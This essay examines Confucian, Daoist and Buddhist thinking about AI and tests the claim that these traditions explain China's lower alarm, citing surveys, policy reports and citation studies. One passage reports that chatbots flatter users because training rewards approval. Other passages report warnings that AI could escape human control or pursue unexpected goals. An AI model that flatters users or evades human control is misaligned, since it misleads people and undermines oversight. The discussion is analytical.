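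In an essay for Georgetown University's Berkley Center, the political philosopher Daniel Bell writes that Confucians will welcome robot caregivers that give old or disabled people more time with those they love, but will worry about robots that create an illusion of emotion. He judges self-driving cars the same way, since a family can talk properly when nobody has to drive. On this view, a robot that helps care for a man's mother is good if he spends the time it saves visiting her, but not if it becomes his excuse for staying away.

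*Too Perfect to Be Like a Human?*, an article on emotional AI in health care, is more pessimistic. It argues that such systems can at best simulate emotional exchange, since they have neither real emotions nor a virtuous character, and it warns that they may weaken children's sense of responsibility. A Chinese article, *AI 阿铁可以行孝吗* ("Can the AI A-Tie practise filial piety?"), sees nursing robots, like technology generally, as both a rescue and a danger. It argues that such a robot does more than provide a service, because it changes the relationships around it.

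These arguments depend partly on what sons and daughters do with the time they save, which philosophy cannot establish. They also assume that the children would otherwise visit, but many old people have no children, or have children who would not have come anyway. For them the alternative to the robot may be being alone, and Gan's objection loses much of its force. The worry about false affection remains, and is perhaps worse, because nobody else is around to notice.

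### AI as a moral coach

Stephen Angle, an American scholar of Confucianism, is more hopeful. He thinks AI programs might supervise or even guide people's self-reflection more effectively than existing methods, helping more people come closer to being a *junzi*, the exemplary person of Confucian ethics. For example, a program could go through a week of someone's messages and point out that he was patient with his boss and rude to his mother. Confucians already keep diaries and ask friends for criticism, so a program that helps with self-examination would fit the tradition.

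An essay from the Berkley Center objects to AI companionship on Confucian grounds. Exemplary persons must be especially watchful when they are alone, because that is when they can examine the slightest movements of their own minds. A companion that promises they will never be alone takes away that opportunity, and the essay calls the promise "morally corrosive". The objection is strong against a chatbot that talks all day but weaker against a coach that someone consults for ten minutes on a Sunday, and Angle could ask for the second kind.

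A harder problem is that people may want a moral coach who flatters them. Xunzi wrote that anyone who criticises him correctly is his teacher and anyone who flatters him is his enemy. Developers have repeatedly found that chatbots flatter their users, partly because users like flattery and training rewards what users like. A company that sells moral coaching by subscription has an obvious financial reason to flatter its customers rather than criticise them.

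An AI coach could do too much for people even if it is honest. If it tells a man to apologise to his mother and drafts the apology, she gets a good message but he has not improved. A sports coach doesn't run the race for the athlete, and Angle's proposal needs a similar limit. Li adds that if AI someday gives people knowledge through a direct connection to the brain, Confucians will have to value book learning less and learning virtue more. Angle's question would then matter more, because virtue would be most of what was left to study.

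### The gardener who refused a machine

Daoists have an old story about whether to accept a useful machine. In the *Zhuangzi*, Confucius's disciple Zigong meets a gardener who is watering his plots with a jar he fills at a well. Zigong tells him about a device that can irrigate a hundred plots a day with very little labour. The gardener already knows about it but would be ashamed to use it. His teacher told him that ingenious devices lead to ingenious affairs and then to ingenious minds, and that such a mind loses its simplicity and can no longer rest in the Way.

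Li accepts that the gardener would lose something, just as phones and aeroplanes ended the poetry of letters from a distant lover and month-long voyages with the same fellow passengers. But he thinks the gardener's refusal makes sense only if simplicity is essential to being human. Since he has argued that humans have no such essence, he sees no reason to mourn the loss of simplicity, and even suggests celebrating that loss.

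Li says someone might value simplicity as essential to being human or as essential to a good life, but his argument addresses only the first reason. The gardener can agree that humans have no fixed nature and still say that a calculating, restless mind is a bad one to have. For example, someone who picks up a phone to check the time and puts it down twenty minutes later can regret the distraction without a theory of human essence.

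The *Zhuangzi* may not fully support the gardener's view. When Zigong reports the meeting, Confucius replies that the man knows one thing and does not know a second. Readers disagree about how seriously to take this reply, but it leaves open the possibility that a wiser person could use the machine and keep his peace of mind. *Dominating things without being dominated by objects* takes roughly that position, building on a phrase from elsewhere in the *Zhuangzi*. It proposes principles for AI such as governing without going against nature and respecting the equality of things. These make sense as advice to a user, but a regulator would struggle to tell which products broke them.

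Robin Wang, a Daoist philosopher in Los Angeles, judges AI by whether it can bring people closer to the Dao. AI fails this test if it alienates people from the natural world or wipes them out. If people can redirect it towards unity with themselves, each other and nature, a Daoist could support it. A program that helps a farmer plant at the right time could therefore pass while an app that keeps him indoors fails, even if the same model runs both. The test's weakness is that people disagree about what the Dao is, as Wang knows, so two honest judges could reach opposite verdicts.

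Gai Fei is much more enthusiastic. She writes from within Daoist religion, whose followers seek to transcend ordinary human life and become immortal. She thinks superintelligence comes directly out of this longing and may help people satisfy it sooner. She wonders whether Daoists will have to add a new class, "digital celestials", to their ranks of immortals. Big Think links her argument to inner alchemy, the Daoist practice of refining the body from within, and to the idea of a metallic body. Gai Fei doesn't think it matters whether a superintelligence is conscious, and she sees little point in trying to give it human values when people know so little about how any mind arises.

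The last step in Gai's argument is the dangerous one, because ignorance about a new mind is at least as much a reason for caution as for letting it be. The Daoist comparison also counts against her. Those who sought immortality in that tradition used moral practice as well as medicine and meditation, and a machine that became superhuman through computing power would have done none of this. It could be a celestial in her sense without being kind. But unlike many human-centred accounts, her view allows for something greater than humans without assuming it must be an enemy.

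Liu Fenghe, the Buddhist in the group, neither promotes AI nor rejects it. He thinks developing it may be as necessary as food and clothing, and that enlightened people could use it to help others towards enlightenment. If machines did terrible harm, he would hold the humans behind them responsible. But he also says that enlightened people would remain unfazed, because nothing can destroy Being, the unchanging reality that everything manifests. This may comfort those who share his metaphysics, but it is nearly useless as guidance on safety, since it would apply just as well to a nuclear war. Buddhist compassion gives a much better reason to act, because not everyone who would be hurt is enlightened.

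Urbanomic's page for *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, a collection on Chinese thought and AI, sets out the underlying question of whether a machine is one of the "ten thousand things" that share in the Dao or a break in the order that joins heaven, earth and humans. Gai takes the first view and the gardener leans towards the second. Knowing the answer would not settle what to do about any particular machine, because harmful things such as cholera are presumably among the ten thousand things too.

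Much Chinese philosophy treats AI as a question about power. Di Toro searched China's main academic database for "AI ethics" and found 151 articles from the first half of 2025. Liu Yongmou, a philosopher of technology at Renmin University in Beijing, is best known for his work on technocracy, the running of society by scientific methods and technical experts, which he would permit only within limits. The gardener in the old story could refuse a machine for his own vegetables, but Liu's concern extends to machines the gardener could not have refused, such as one used by the tax office.

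### Can machines match minds?

Several contributors to the Berggruen book conflate what a machine can do with whether it experiences anything. In *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, a Japanese-language survey of Chinese AI ethics research from 2017 to early 2021, Hou (2022) found a related division between researchers who asked whether present AI is a subject in its own right and those who asked what would follow if a future AI were one.

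Robin Wang's idea of "yinyang intelligence" is partly about the ability to cope with constant change and a future nobody can fully predict, and to work with an order that emerges instead of one set in advance. Yin and yang are the paired forces whose interplay, in Chinese thought, produces everything that happens. Wang wrote in 2021 that AI "cannot grasp *ziran*", or spontaneity. She also said that flowing like the Dao depends on *shen*, or spirit, which can live in a human body. But she thought AI might learn from Daoism to go beyond its binary logic, and she left open whether it could produce groundbreaking ideas.

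The results of 2026 have largely answered that last question. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate solutions. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the construction completely new. In November, OpenAI's general-purpose models, with some help from specialised models, designed new proteins that showed signs of binding to their targets in laboratory tests. Nobody had specified these answers in advance. Machine intelligence now exceeds that of humans in parts of mathematics, although Song reported that many Chinese philosophers were not convinced it would do so.

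Wang's doubts are more convincing for open-ended work. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on first attempts. They may have lacked something like yinyang intelligence, but this is a gap in performance, and such gaps have been closing quickly.

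Wang (2026) has since changed the emphasis. *The Bright Machine and the Dim Human* starts from the idea in the *Daodejing*, the book ascribed to Laozi, that the bright Dao appears dim. AI systems work by reducing uncertainty, whereas a person can hesitate, stay silent or leave a meaning open. Wang calls this human ability "dim knowing" and says that machines cannot choose to dim themselves. Developers can train a model to admit uncertainty or decline to answer, so the behaviour alone does not separate people from machines. If Wang means that machines have no conscious self that could choose, she has moved from a claim about ability to one about consciousness, which a mathematical proof cannot refute.

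Zhang Xianglong, who died a few months before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, was more willing than Wang to see the beginnings of a mind in a machine. He drew on phenomenology, which treats the experience of time as basic to consciousness. To hear a melody, for example, a listener has to hold the last few notes in mind and expect the next ones. Zhang argued that deep learning, in which a program adjusts itself through repeated trials, shows some ability to live in time like this. He called this ability "the seeds of consciousness", but added that human-like intelligence was still a long way off.

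The comparison is suggestive and fits today's language models rather well, since they use the preceding words to predict the next one. But a system can use its past to predict its future without experiencing either, as weather models do. Zhang would have to show that the right structure in time is sufficient for experience, not just necessary. He also welcomed the prospect only with conditions. He wanted families and Confucian communities to become strong enough to tame AI with kindness and compassion.

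Liu Fenghe denies that a machine could ever be conscious. He argues that only being, which has no beginning or end, can produce consciousness. Human consciousness begins and ends, so in his view it is itself a product and cannot produce consciousness. Since people design AI with that consciousness, AI cannot become conscious. He regards a machine's apparent perception or analysis as only an extension of human abilities.

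But Liu also says that AI, like everything else, is a product of Being. He therefore needs to explain why Being can produce a conscious child through two parents but could not produce a conscious machine through engineers. Engineers do not design most of what a modern AI system learns, which weakens the possible reply that machines are designed and children are not. Many Buddhists would also question the premise that everything is a product of Being, because they deny that anything permanent lies behind appearances. In conversations with scientists published in 1992, the Dalai Lama declined to rule out that a computer might one day serve as the physical basis for a stream of consciousness.

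Other Buddhists reserve a different quality for humans. An essay from the Berkley Center distinguishes intelligence from *prajna*, the wisdom that Buddhists seek, and says that AI only imitates the operations of human cognition. The distinction is useful because people can be very good at mathematics without being wise. It also means that almost no discovery about what machines can do could disprove the essay's claim.

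Some Confucians think a body is what machines lack. The Chinese word *xin*, often translated as "heart-mind", covers thought, emotion and desire together, and Di Toro doubts that anyone could give empathy to a being that feels nothing. Fu Changzhen (2026), in *见与未见* ("Seen and Unseen"), bases a research direction on a similar idea. The title recalls a king in the *Mencius* who saw a frightened ox on its way to sacrifice, could not bear it, and ordered that a sheep he had not seen take its place. For Fu, moral feeling begins with this kind of seeing, which requires a living body in a particular situation. Fu hopes that this embodied ethics can give general-purpose robots a better foundation than calculation and simulation alone.

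Giving a robot a camera and legs would not be enough, because it could stand in front of the ox and detect only an obstacle. But the emphasis on bodies corrects a habit of judging minds by their fluency in language. In the Berggruen Institute's *On Human Questions*, a critic of a scheme for uploading minds through text argues that animals' simpler brains should be easier to upload, yet the scheme would exclude animals entirely because they have no language.

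### What they add to rights and consequences

Most Western discussion of AI ethics is about what rights people have against a system, or what good and harm it will do. Zhu (2023) argues that the dominant approaches have been individualistic and rule-based, and that they struggle with the unstable situations in which people deal with AI. A Confucian asks what role the machine has, and what the machine and people owe each other because of that role.

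A care robot's role can guide it more clearly than a calculation of total benefit. A robot that always aimed at the greatest benefit might leave a widow in the middle of dinner because two neighbours needed help slightly more. JeeLoo Liu objects to this kind of robot, which would pursue social utility with no regard for justice, kindness or relationships. A robot whose role was to care for the widow would have a reason to stay. But roles give little guidance in an emergency ward with one doctor and forty patients, where someone has to work out how to do the most good.

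In a related proposal, reported in Neuroscience News' *Rights or Rites?*, the ethicist Tae Wan Kim would give robots rites, meaning role obligations, instead of rights, which he considers adversarial. Cooperation between people and robots sounds better than litigation, but if robots turned out to be capable of suffering, giving them duties without any protection would be very bad for them.

Western philosophers hold many similar views. Care ethics, which Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings developed in the 1980s, also starts from particular relationships, and the article on A-Tie uses it alongside Confucianism. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel have argued that a robot's moral standing depends more on how people relate to it than on its inner properties. Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that intelligence needs a body. Heidegger feared that modern technology leads people to see everything, including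 themselves, as stock to be used. His fear is close to the gardener's worry about an ingenious mind.

*Daoism, Heidegger, and AI* (2026) brings the last two together and discusses a recent case. *Hypnocracy*, a successful book about the manipulation of attention, appeared under the name of an invented philosopher. The Italian publisher Andrea Colamedici planned it as an experiment, and a group of people produced it with AI. Journalists asked to interview the author. Someone judging the hoax by rights would ask whom it wronged, and someone judging it by consequences would ask what damage it did. The gardener would ask what happens to readers who learn that any author might be invented.

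The Confucian ranking of care is harder to match in Western ethics because it lets a being count for something without counting as much as a person. Western ethics has versions of this for animals, but Mencius puts parents, strangers and things on one scale. Self-cultivation also makes the character of the builder and the user a concern from the start. A consequentialist can include all this by counting the son's neglected habits as a harm, but assessments of care robots rarely include such habits.

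Rights are still necessary, because a role protects someone only while the other person performs it. If the son stops calling and the robot handles his mother roughly, knowing that both have failed in their duties will not help her much. She needs a claim against them and an official who has to hear it.

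## Do these traditions explain why China seems less alarmed about AI?

Song thinks the three traditions have affected China's public mood as well as its philosophers' opinions. She hypothesizes that non-anthropocentrism, acceptance of uncertainty and change, and the stress on self-cultivation partly explain why existential risks from technologies such as AI have caused "much less panic" in China than in the West. She qualifies this with "probably" and "perhaps".

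The three ideas would reduce alarm about AI in different ways. People who never saw themselves as the highest beings would have less status to lose when a more intelligent one arrives, and Song points out that humans have always lived alongside beings that surpass them in some respects. People who learn from the *Book of Changes* that everything changes may find an unpredictable future less frightening. Song quotes Richard Wilhelm, who translated the book into German: "There is no situation without a way out." Self-cultivation would shift attention from the machine to its makers, who cannot build morally sound AI unless they are responsible people.

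But each idea could also make people more worried. Song says that AI is not a natural development, so living in harmony with nature may mean guiding AI and sometimes suppressing it, which she reports many philosophers in China advocate. Wilhelm's sentence is good advice for someone facing bankruptcy, but there is no way out of human extinction. Anyone who thinks people are the real problem has a reason to fear giving them more powerful machines.

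Song is also unclear about whose calm she wants to explain. The essay's subtitle mentions "some Chinese philosophers", but the text moves on to China, "the East" and "the Chinese". Even among the philosophers, she finds that Confucian scholars "seem to be the most alarmed". This doesn't refute her, because they worry more about families and the care of old people than about extinction. But Confucianism has probably shaped Chinese family life and government more than the other two traditions, and it is odd if the most influential of the three produces the least calm. The philosophers who doubt that machines will surpass humans also have a reason to be calm about superintelligence that doesn't depend on Daoism.

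### Is there really less alarm?

The Chinese public is more positive about AI than the American public. In spring 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked 23,685 adults in 32 countries whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos recruits its respondents online and cautions that those in China are more urban, better educated and richer than the population as a whole. The question is also about products and services, and someone who likes these can still fear superintelligence, so the survey does not show a lack of alarm about existential risk.

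People in China do worry about some aspects of AI. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fears of AI displacing workers have risen sharply over the past two years among ordinary people, policy experts and, as far as he can tell, senior officials. The Communist Party is now also concerned about the level of public anxiety. Wei (2026) writes in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?* that young Chinese nonetheless feel less threatened than young Americans, mainly because of different economic outlooks and job prospects.

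Some of China's leading scientists have worried about much worse outcomes than unemployment. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three of the most outspoken. One of them, Huang Tiejun, chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. In 2015 he wrote that nothing fundamental prevented people from building a "superbrain". He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than humanity, but did not know "whether we'll encounter angels or devils". In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4. He has since said it is better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear, but his academy has produced little safety research.

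Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which AI capability and safety should advance together, along a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. His laboratory does much of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University helped found the field of AI in China in the 1970s. He said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines came close to human intelligence, but had already lost control while machines were still rudimentary. He has also warned that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Zhang has a commercial interest in the subject as chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, but he also has decades of experience with the technology.

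These three scientists were chosen because they speak out, so we can't infer from them what most Chinese scientists think, but they show that someone can grow up with this heritage and still be alarmed. Their reasons are also familiar from Western research: nobody fully understands how the models work, the models behave unreliably, and a system that improves itself could escape control. In 2015 Huang hoped that humanity would merge into a grander evolution, which sounds rather like Song's non-anthropocentrism. But some technologists in California have hoped for the same thing, and Huang ended his article with a remark by Alan Turing, which he translated into Classical Chinese.

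### How the alarm grew

In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Sheehan traces how concern in China about extreme AI risks spread from a few scientists around 2020 to the Party leadership in 2024. An early sign was the 2021 paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Its authors included Huang and Gao Wen, the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. They argued that if a system began improving itself and far surpassed humans, the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures.

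ChatGPT prompted public discussion of such concerns. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, and Xue Lan, an influential government adviser, joined Western scientists in warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for systems to oversee AI safety, in a passage that also dealt with food, drugs and biological hazards. Sheehan infers that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, but he is careful about the wording because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An official who uses it may be thinking of AI escaping human control, hacking or forbidden political opinions.

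Institutions followed, but they were not very powerful. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025. It gave a platform to experts who appear genuinely worried about catastrophe, including Yao and Xue. Its main job was to represent China abroad, and unlike its British and American counterparts, it did not test models itself. The immediate priority of China's leaders was still economic growth.

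In November 2026, writers for *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, said that advanced models already showed signs of slipping out of human control. They warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. It adds that some readers may take the warning for the journal's own view, and that it does not call for slowing down.

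Song's hypothesis cannot explain this rise, because the heritage it cites, including the *Book of Changes*, stayed the same between 2020 and 2026. It could still explain the gap between the two countries, since a stable heritage could have kept alarm lower in China than in America throughout. But whatever effect the heritage has, it did not prevent a chatbot and a few years of argument from changing what senior people said.

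Chinese attitudes to climate change followed a similar course. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that Chinese policymakers now genuinely believe in the danger and want to act on it, but dates the turning point to the late 2000s. The doctrine that humans and nature are one was already more than two thousand years old by then. Chan thinks policymakers will likewise have to see AI safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand.

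### Japan, South Korea and Singapore

If Confucian and Buddhist ideas make people calmer about AI, people in other countries influenced by those ideas should be calmer too. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half of Americans were more concerned, compared with 28% of people in Japan and 16% in South Korea, the lowest share of any country surveyed.

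These figures are the best support for Song in any of the surveys. Japan and South Korea are democracies with lively newspapers, so neither Communist Party rule nor Chinese censorship can explain why their people worry less. But only about a fifth of people in Israel and India were mainly concerned. Israel owes little to Confucius or the Buddha, and the Hebrew Bible says that God made humans in his own image and gave them dominion over the animals. Buddhism began in India, but the country is now mostly Hindu. Low concern has more than one cause, and in South Korea the cause could as easily be the electronics industry as philosophy.

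The neighbours also differ in how much they like AI. In a late 2021 Ipsos survey of 28 countries, 78% of respondents in China agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 62% in South Korea, 42% in Japan and 35% in the United States. On this measure Japan was much closer to America than to China. Song could reply that she is explaining why people don't panic about AI, not why they like its products, and the Japanese may well be neither frightened nor impressed. But in that case she could not use China's enthusiasm as evidence.

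Neither survey covered Singapore, where about three quarters of citizens and permanent residents are ethnically Chinese. Its government has supported international work on AI safety, including the research agenda that became the Singapore Consensus. This shows that leaders of a largely Chinese society can take the danger seriously, but not how worried Singaporeans are.

### Other reasons for calm

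One possible reason is that people in China expect the state to deal with a rogue machine. In a New York Times report, which the Straits Times carried as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo writes that computer scientists in Silicon Valley lie awake worrying about an AI that nobody can stop, whereas officials in Beijing could simply cut the power, shut down the internet and arrest the people responsible. An AI-generated summary above the report also gives a version of Song's explanation, that Chinese culture sees AI as part of nature rather than as a destructive force.

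Trust in the state would explain why people fear AI less, but it wouldn't make them right. Chinese police cannot shut down a computer in Texas, and writers in *Qiushi* concede that no single country can handle such risks alone. The state does not seem very confident either. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026) describes an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security. He feared that a convincing fake recording of a senior leader could spread quickly and set off unrest. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke 2026) notes that he did not mention human extinction. Chen is alarmed about AI, but he fears what people will do with it.

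Officials also have a strong reason to want AI quickly. Sheehan quotes an old Party phrase: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Lee reports that China's "AI+" plan aims for more than 70% use of AI agents and new kinds of smart device by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Before 2025, the government mainly wanted to help Chinese companies catch up with American ones. It became more confident after the Chinese company DeepSeek's success, and the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) links that confidence to a new promise to create and improve AI laws. If this is right, official caution depends partly on whether officials think China is ahead or behind.

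openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* connects popular pride in Huawei and DeepSeek to the "Century of Humiliation", the period from the Opium Wars onward when foreign powers repeatedly defeated China. Many Chinese people learned at school that their country suffered because it lacked modern technology, so they may see a slowdown in AI development as a greater danger than the technology itself.

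Many people in China also have a different idea of what AI will become. Sheehan tells Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Americans judge each new development by whether AGI is getting close, while Chinese leaders see AI as a way to improve many industries. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* reports that Sun Weimin, chief engineer of China's internet regulator, has called large models overhyped and still far from being real production tools. These expectations are probably the simplest explanation for why China seems less alarmed, because people who expect AI to improve factories are unlikely to worry about superintelligence, whatever they believe about humanity's place in the cosmos.

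This explanation is weaker now than it was a few years ago. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who spoke to Thompson, thinks Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most observers believe, though he calls himself an outlier. In a leaked transcript from May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was also committed to building AGI. If more Chinese researchers now expect very powerful machines, some of them will probably become frightened, and the warnings of 2026 fit this.

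Perhaps American alarm is what needs explaining. American Affairs traces OpenAI's focus on AGI to early safety thinkers among the effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and the rationalists, an overlapping community interested in clear reasoning that has long discussed superintelligence. Jordan Schneider, who edits the newsletter ChinaTalk, told Thompson that the people building AI in the West grew up on science fiction about life after AGI and believe they are building it. If so, Western fears of AI owe much to a few small groups and what they read, and China may be calmer simply because those groups have less influence there. The weakest point in Song's comparison of China with "the West" may be that she treats the West's reaction as the normal one.

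### Censorship and suspicion

Chinese people may also be more worried than they sound. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* cautions that prominent people generally avoid saying things that conflict with Party guidelines, and that some repeat messages they have been told to promote. They can speak more freely when the leadership has not settled on a policy, as was the case with extreme AI risk for most of the past few years. Survey respondents may be careful too, especially if a question seems to invite criticism of a national priority.

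However, Chinese censors do not seem to suppress talk of doom as such. In September 2026, a state newspaper's website carried a report that three researchers at the American company Anthropic feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated into English in Cowhig, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, 2026). The same month, a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, spread widely in China. It described two possible futures (Irene Zhang, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, 2026). In one, AI brings about communism and everybody lives better. In the other, a few technology companies control most resources and a tiny minority gets the best AI. Liu broke off partway through describing the first future, saying he was worried about the censors, then described the second without any such remark.

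Liu's post also shows that someone can distrust American AI companies without being calm about AI. He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone. But he expects machines to match him within a year at his speciality, writing the low-level code that makes models run fast. He keeps working because other companies would build the same systems without him, and calls this a "cruel arms race".

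Suspicion does explain much of the official reaction in 2026. In June and July, Anthropic executives, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and more than a thousand employees of leading companies said that safety might require slowing down. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that Chinese media covered these statements and the government did not respond. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that also proposed a slowdown, but it called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and warned against the Chinese Communist Party by name. Within days, China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering" and the Global Times, a nationalistic state newspaper, described it as a "Cold War script".

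Neither Chinese philosophy nor the proposal to slow down changed much between July and September. The main change was the attack on China, and Sheehan and Zhuang found that the official replies dealt overwhelmingly with that. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei's detailed plan also attracted more attention than the earlier statements, but it is good evidence that the September outburst was about American motives. Among Chinese technologists and policy experts more widely, Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism about those motives and about whether a slowdown could work, but not outright rejection. Some influential policy experts told them they were increasingly concerned about the risks and interested in slowing down as one response.

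Suspicion of Amodei cannot explain the calm Song described, because she wrote about it years before his essay. An older distrust of American technology policy might have contributed, but in 2020 there were far fewer American calls for restraint to distrust.

### What the evidence can separate

Heritage changes too slowly to explain the growth in alarm since 2020, but better AI and higher expectations of it can explain that growth. The low level of concern in South Korea and Japan shows that a country can be fairly relaxed about AI without censorship or one-party rule, although both may still matter in China.

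The influence of philosophy is much harder to separate from that of economic growth. Most adults in China have watched new technology make their families richer, and they have also grown up with at least some Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist ideas. Either could make them hopeful about AI. The government has also used traditional culture to promote new technology. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) describes the murals at a Beijing subway station that opened in 1984, early in the economic reforms. One wall shows ancient myths, including that of the archer Hou Yi, and the opposite wall shows papermaking, printing, the compass and gunpowder. In the usual version of the myth, ten suns are scorching the earth and Hou Yi shoots down nine of them. This story of intervening in nature is as Chinese as anything in Laozi.

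Comparing national averages cannot show whether these traditions explain the difference, because countries differ in too many other ways. A better test would be to survey a few thousand people within China anonymously, asking whether they think humans stand above the rest of nature, how they feel about constant change, how soon they expect superintelligence, and how likely they think it is to cause human extinction. If Song's hypothesis is right, people who hold the traditional views should be less worried about extinction than others of the same age and income who expect superintelligence just as soon.

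## How much Chinese thinking on AI reaches readers of Western languages?

Song's claim that few if any Chinese philosophers' discussions of AI had reached Western-language media should be easier to check than her explanation of China's calm. Someone could search a few years of newspapers for the philosophers' names and note how reporters presented them, but nobody seems to have published such a survey.

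Researchers have counted the original languages of the works that philosophers cite, the angles from which American newspapers cover Chinese technology, and Chinese articles about Western essays on AI. These counts can make Song's claim more or less believable, but they don't test it directly.

### Citations in philosophy journals

The best figures are for academic philosophy. *The Insularity of Anglophone Philosophy* (Schwitzgebel, Huang and colleagues, 2017) examines 93 articles from recent issues of twelve prestigious English-language journals. A coder who knew the field checked the references by hand, because reference lists often don't show that a book is a translation. Of 3,556 citations, 97% were to works first written in English, and 68 of the 93 articles cited nothing else. Of the 2,166 citations to works from 2000 onwards, only one was to a work in another language.

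None of the citations was to a work in Chinese from any period, so neither Confucius nor Zhao Tingyang was cited in the original. Besides English, the only languages cited were ancient Greek, Latin, German, French and Italian. Even if a few percent of such articles cite works in Chinese, a sample of 93 could include none of them. But if one in ten did, the sample would almost certainly have included some.

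The people who run these journals are also concentrated in a few countries. Schwitzgebel and colleagues found that 96% of 562 editorial board members at fifteen journals worked in countries where most people speak English. Two worked in China, including Hong Kong. The researchers also found that, of the hundred recent authors cited most in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standard reference work, only Jürgen Habermas had spent most of his career outside English-speaking countries while writing mainly in a language other than English.

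Philosophers who write in other languages read much more widely. The team repeated the exercise with leading journals in Chinese and Spanish and a looser sample of European journals in French, German and four other languages.

| Journals | Citations | Works in the article's own language | Works in English | Works in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,556 | 97% | (same) | 3% |
| Chinese | 2,929 | 51% | 31% | 17% |
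| Chinese, without three journals on the history of Chinese philosophy | 2,047 | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Spanish | 8,421 | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| Other European | 2,883 | 44% | 30% | 26% |

Outside the history journals, philosophers writing in Chinese cited English works more often than Chinese ones, and the English share rose from 34% in 1996 to 49% in 2016. In a random sample of 100 English works cited in the Chinese journals, 87 dated from after 1945. It is therefore quite normal for a Chinese philosopher to build an argument on Turing and Gödel, as Zhao does, but it would be very unusual for an American to build one on the *Book of Changes* and send it to one of the twelve English journals.

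The three journals on the history of Chinese philosophy were about as insular as the English ones, citing Chinese works 98% of the time. But they cover one specialised subject, while the English journals cover philosophy in general.

These figures are also about ten years old, and they leave out some of the places where Chinese thinking on AI would be most likely to appear. The twelve journals don't specialise in AI ethics or Asian thought. The coders excluded book reviews, so a piece like Zhou's English review of Zhao's 2022 book wouldn't have counted in any journal. They also recorded the language of a work, not the nationality of its author, so work that a Beijing philosopher wrote in English would count as English. Schwitzgebel and colleagues take no position on whether the pattern is bad. They allow that English-language work might be better, or that a common language might be worth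 the drawbacks. Citation counts can't settle that question, but they do show that most philosophers writing for these journals hardly engage with work in other languages, and so are in no position to judge.

### American newspapers on Chinese technology

Song was complaining about the media, and most people never read philosophy journals. The largest relevant study of newspapers is Xie and Jiang's *Digital technology races between China and the US* (2025). It classified 2,106 reports on Chinese digital technology in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal by news frame, the angle from which a report presents its subject. The frame was competition in 48% of the reports, threat in 25%, confrontation in 22% and cooperation in 5%.

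Xie and Jiang also recorded who was behind each frame. Companies accounted for 43% of the reports, governments for 31%, the American media for 13%, and experts and scholars for about 10% (12.8% in the Times and 6.8% in the Journal).

That 10% covers experts of every kind and nationality, because the table of sponsors combines the coding scheme's separate entries for American, Chinese and other experts. The category is broad enough to include a company's lawyers, who are the "Chinese experts" in a 2016 Times story that the paper examines closely. The story is about Adups, a Shanghai company whose software sent data from Android phones to servers in China. Philosophers must account for far less than 10%. However, a report whose angle comes from a company can still quote a philosopher further down, which this method would not count.

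Xie and Jiang say their study covers 2016 to 2023, but their yearly tables stop at 2020 and add up to all 2,106 reports, so the sample probably contains nothing written after ChatGPT's release. The sample also covers much more than AI, since the search terms included 5G, blockchain and cloud computing, and much of the coverage concerned the telecoms company Huawei.

Xie and Jiang, who both work at universities in Shanghai, interpret the coverage more harshly than their figures support. They classified three quarters of the reports as neutral and a fifth as negative, but they argue that neutral coverage also serves as a "strategic tool" for shaping how Americans see China. Perhaps some of it does, but if neutral reports count as evidence of bias along with negative ones, it's hard to see what coverage would count as fair.

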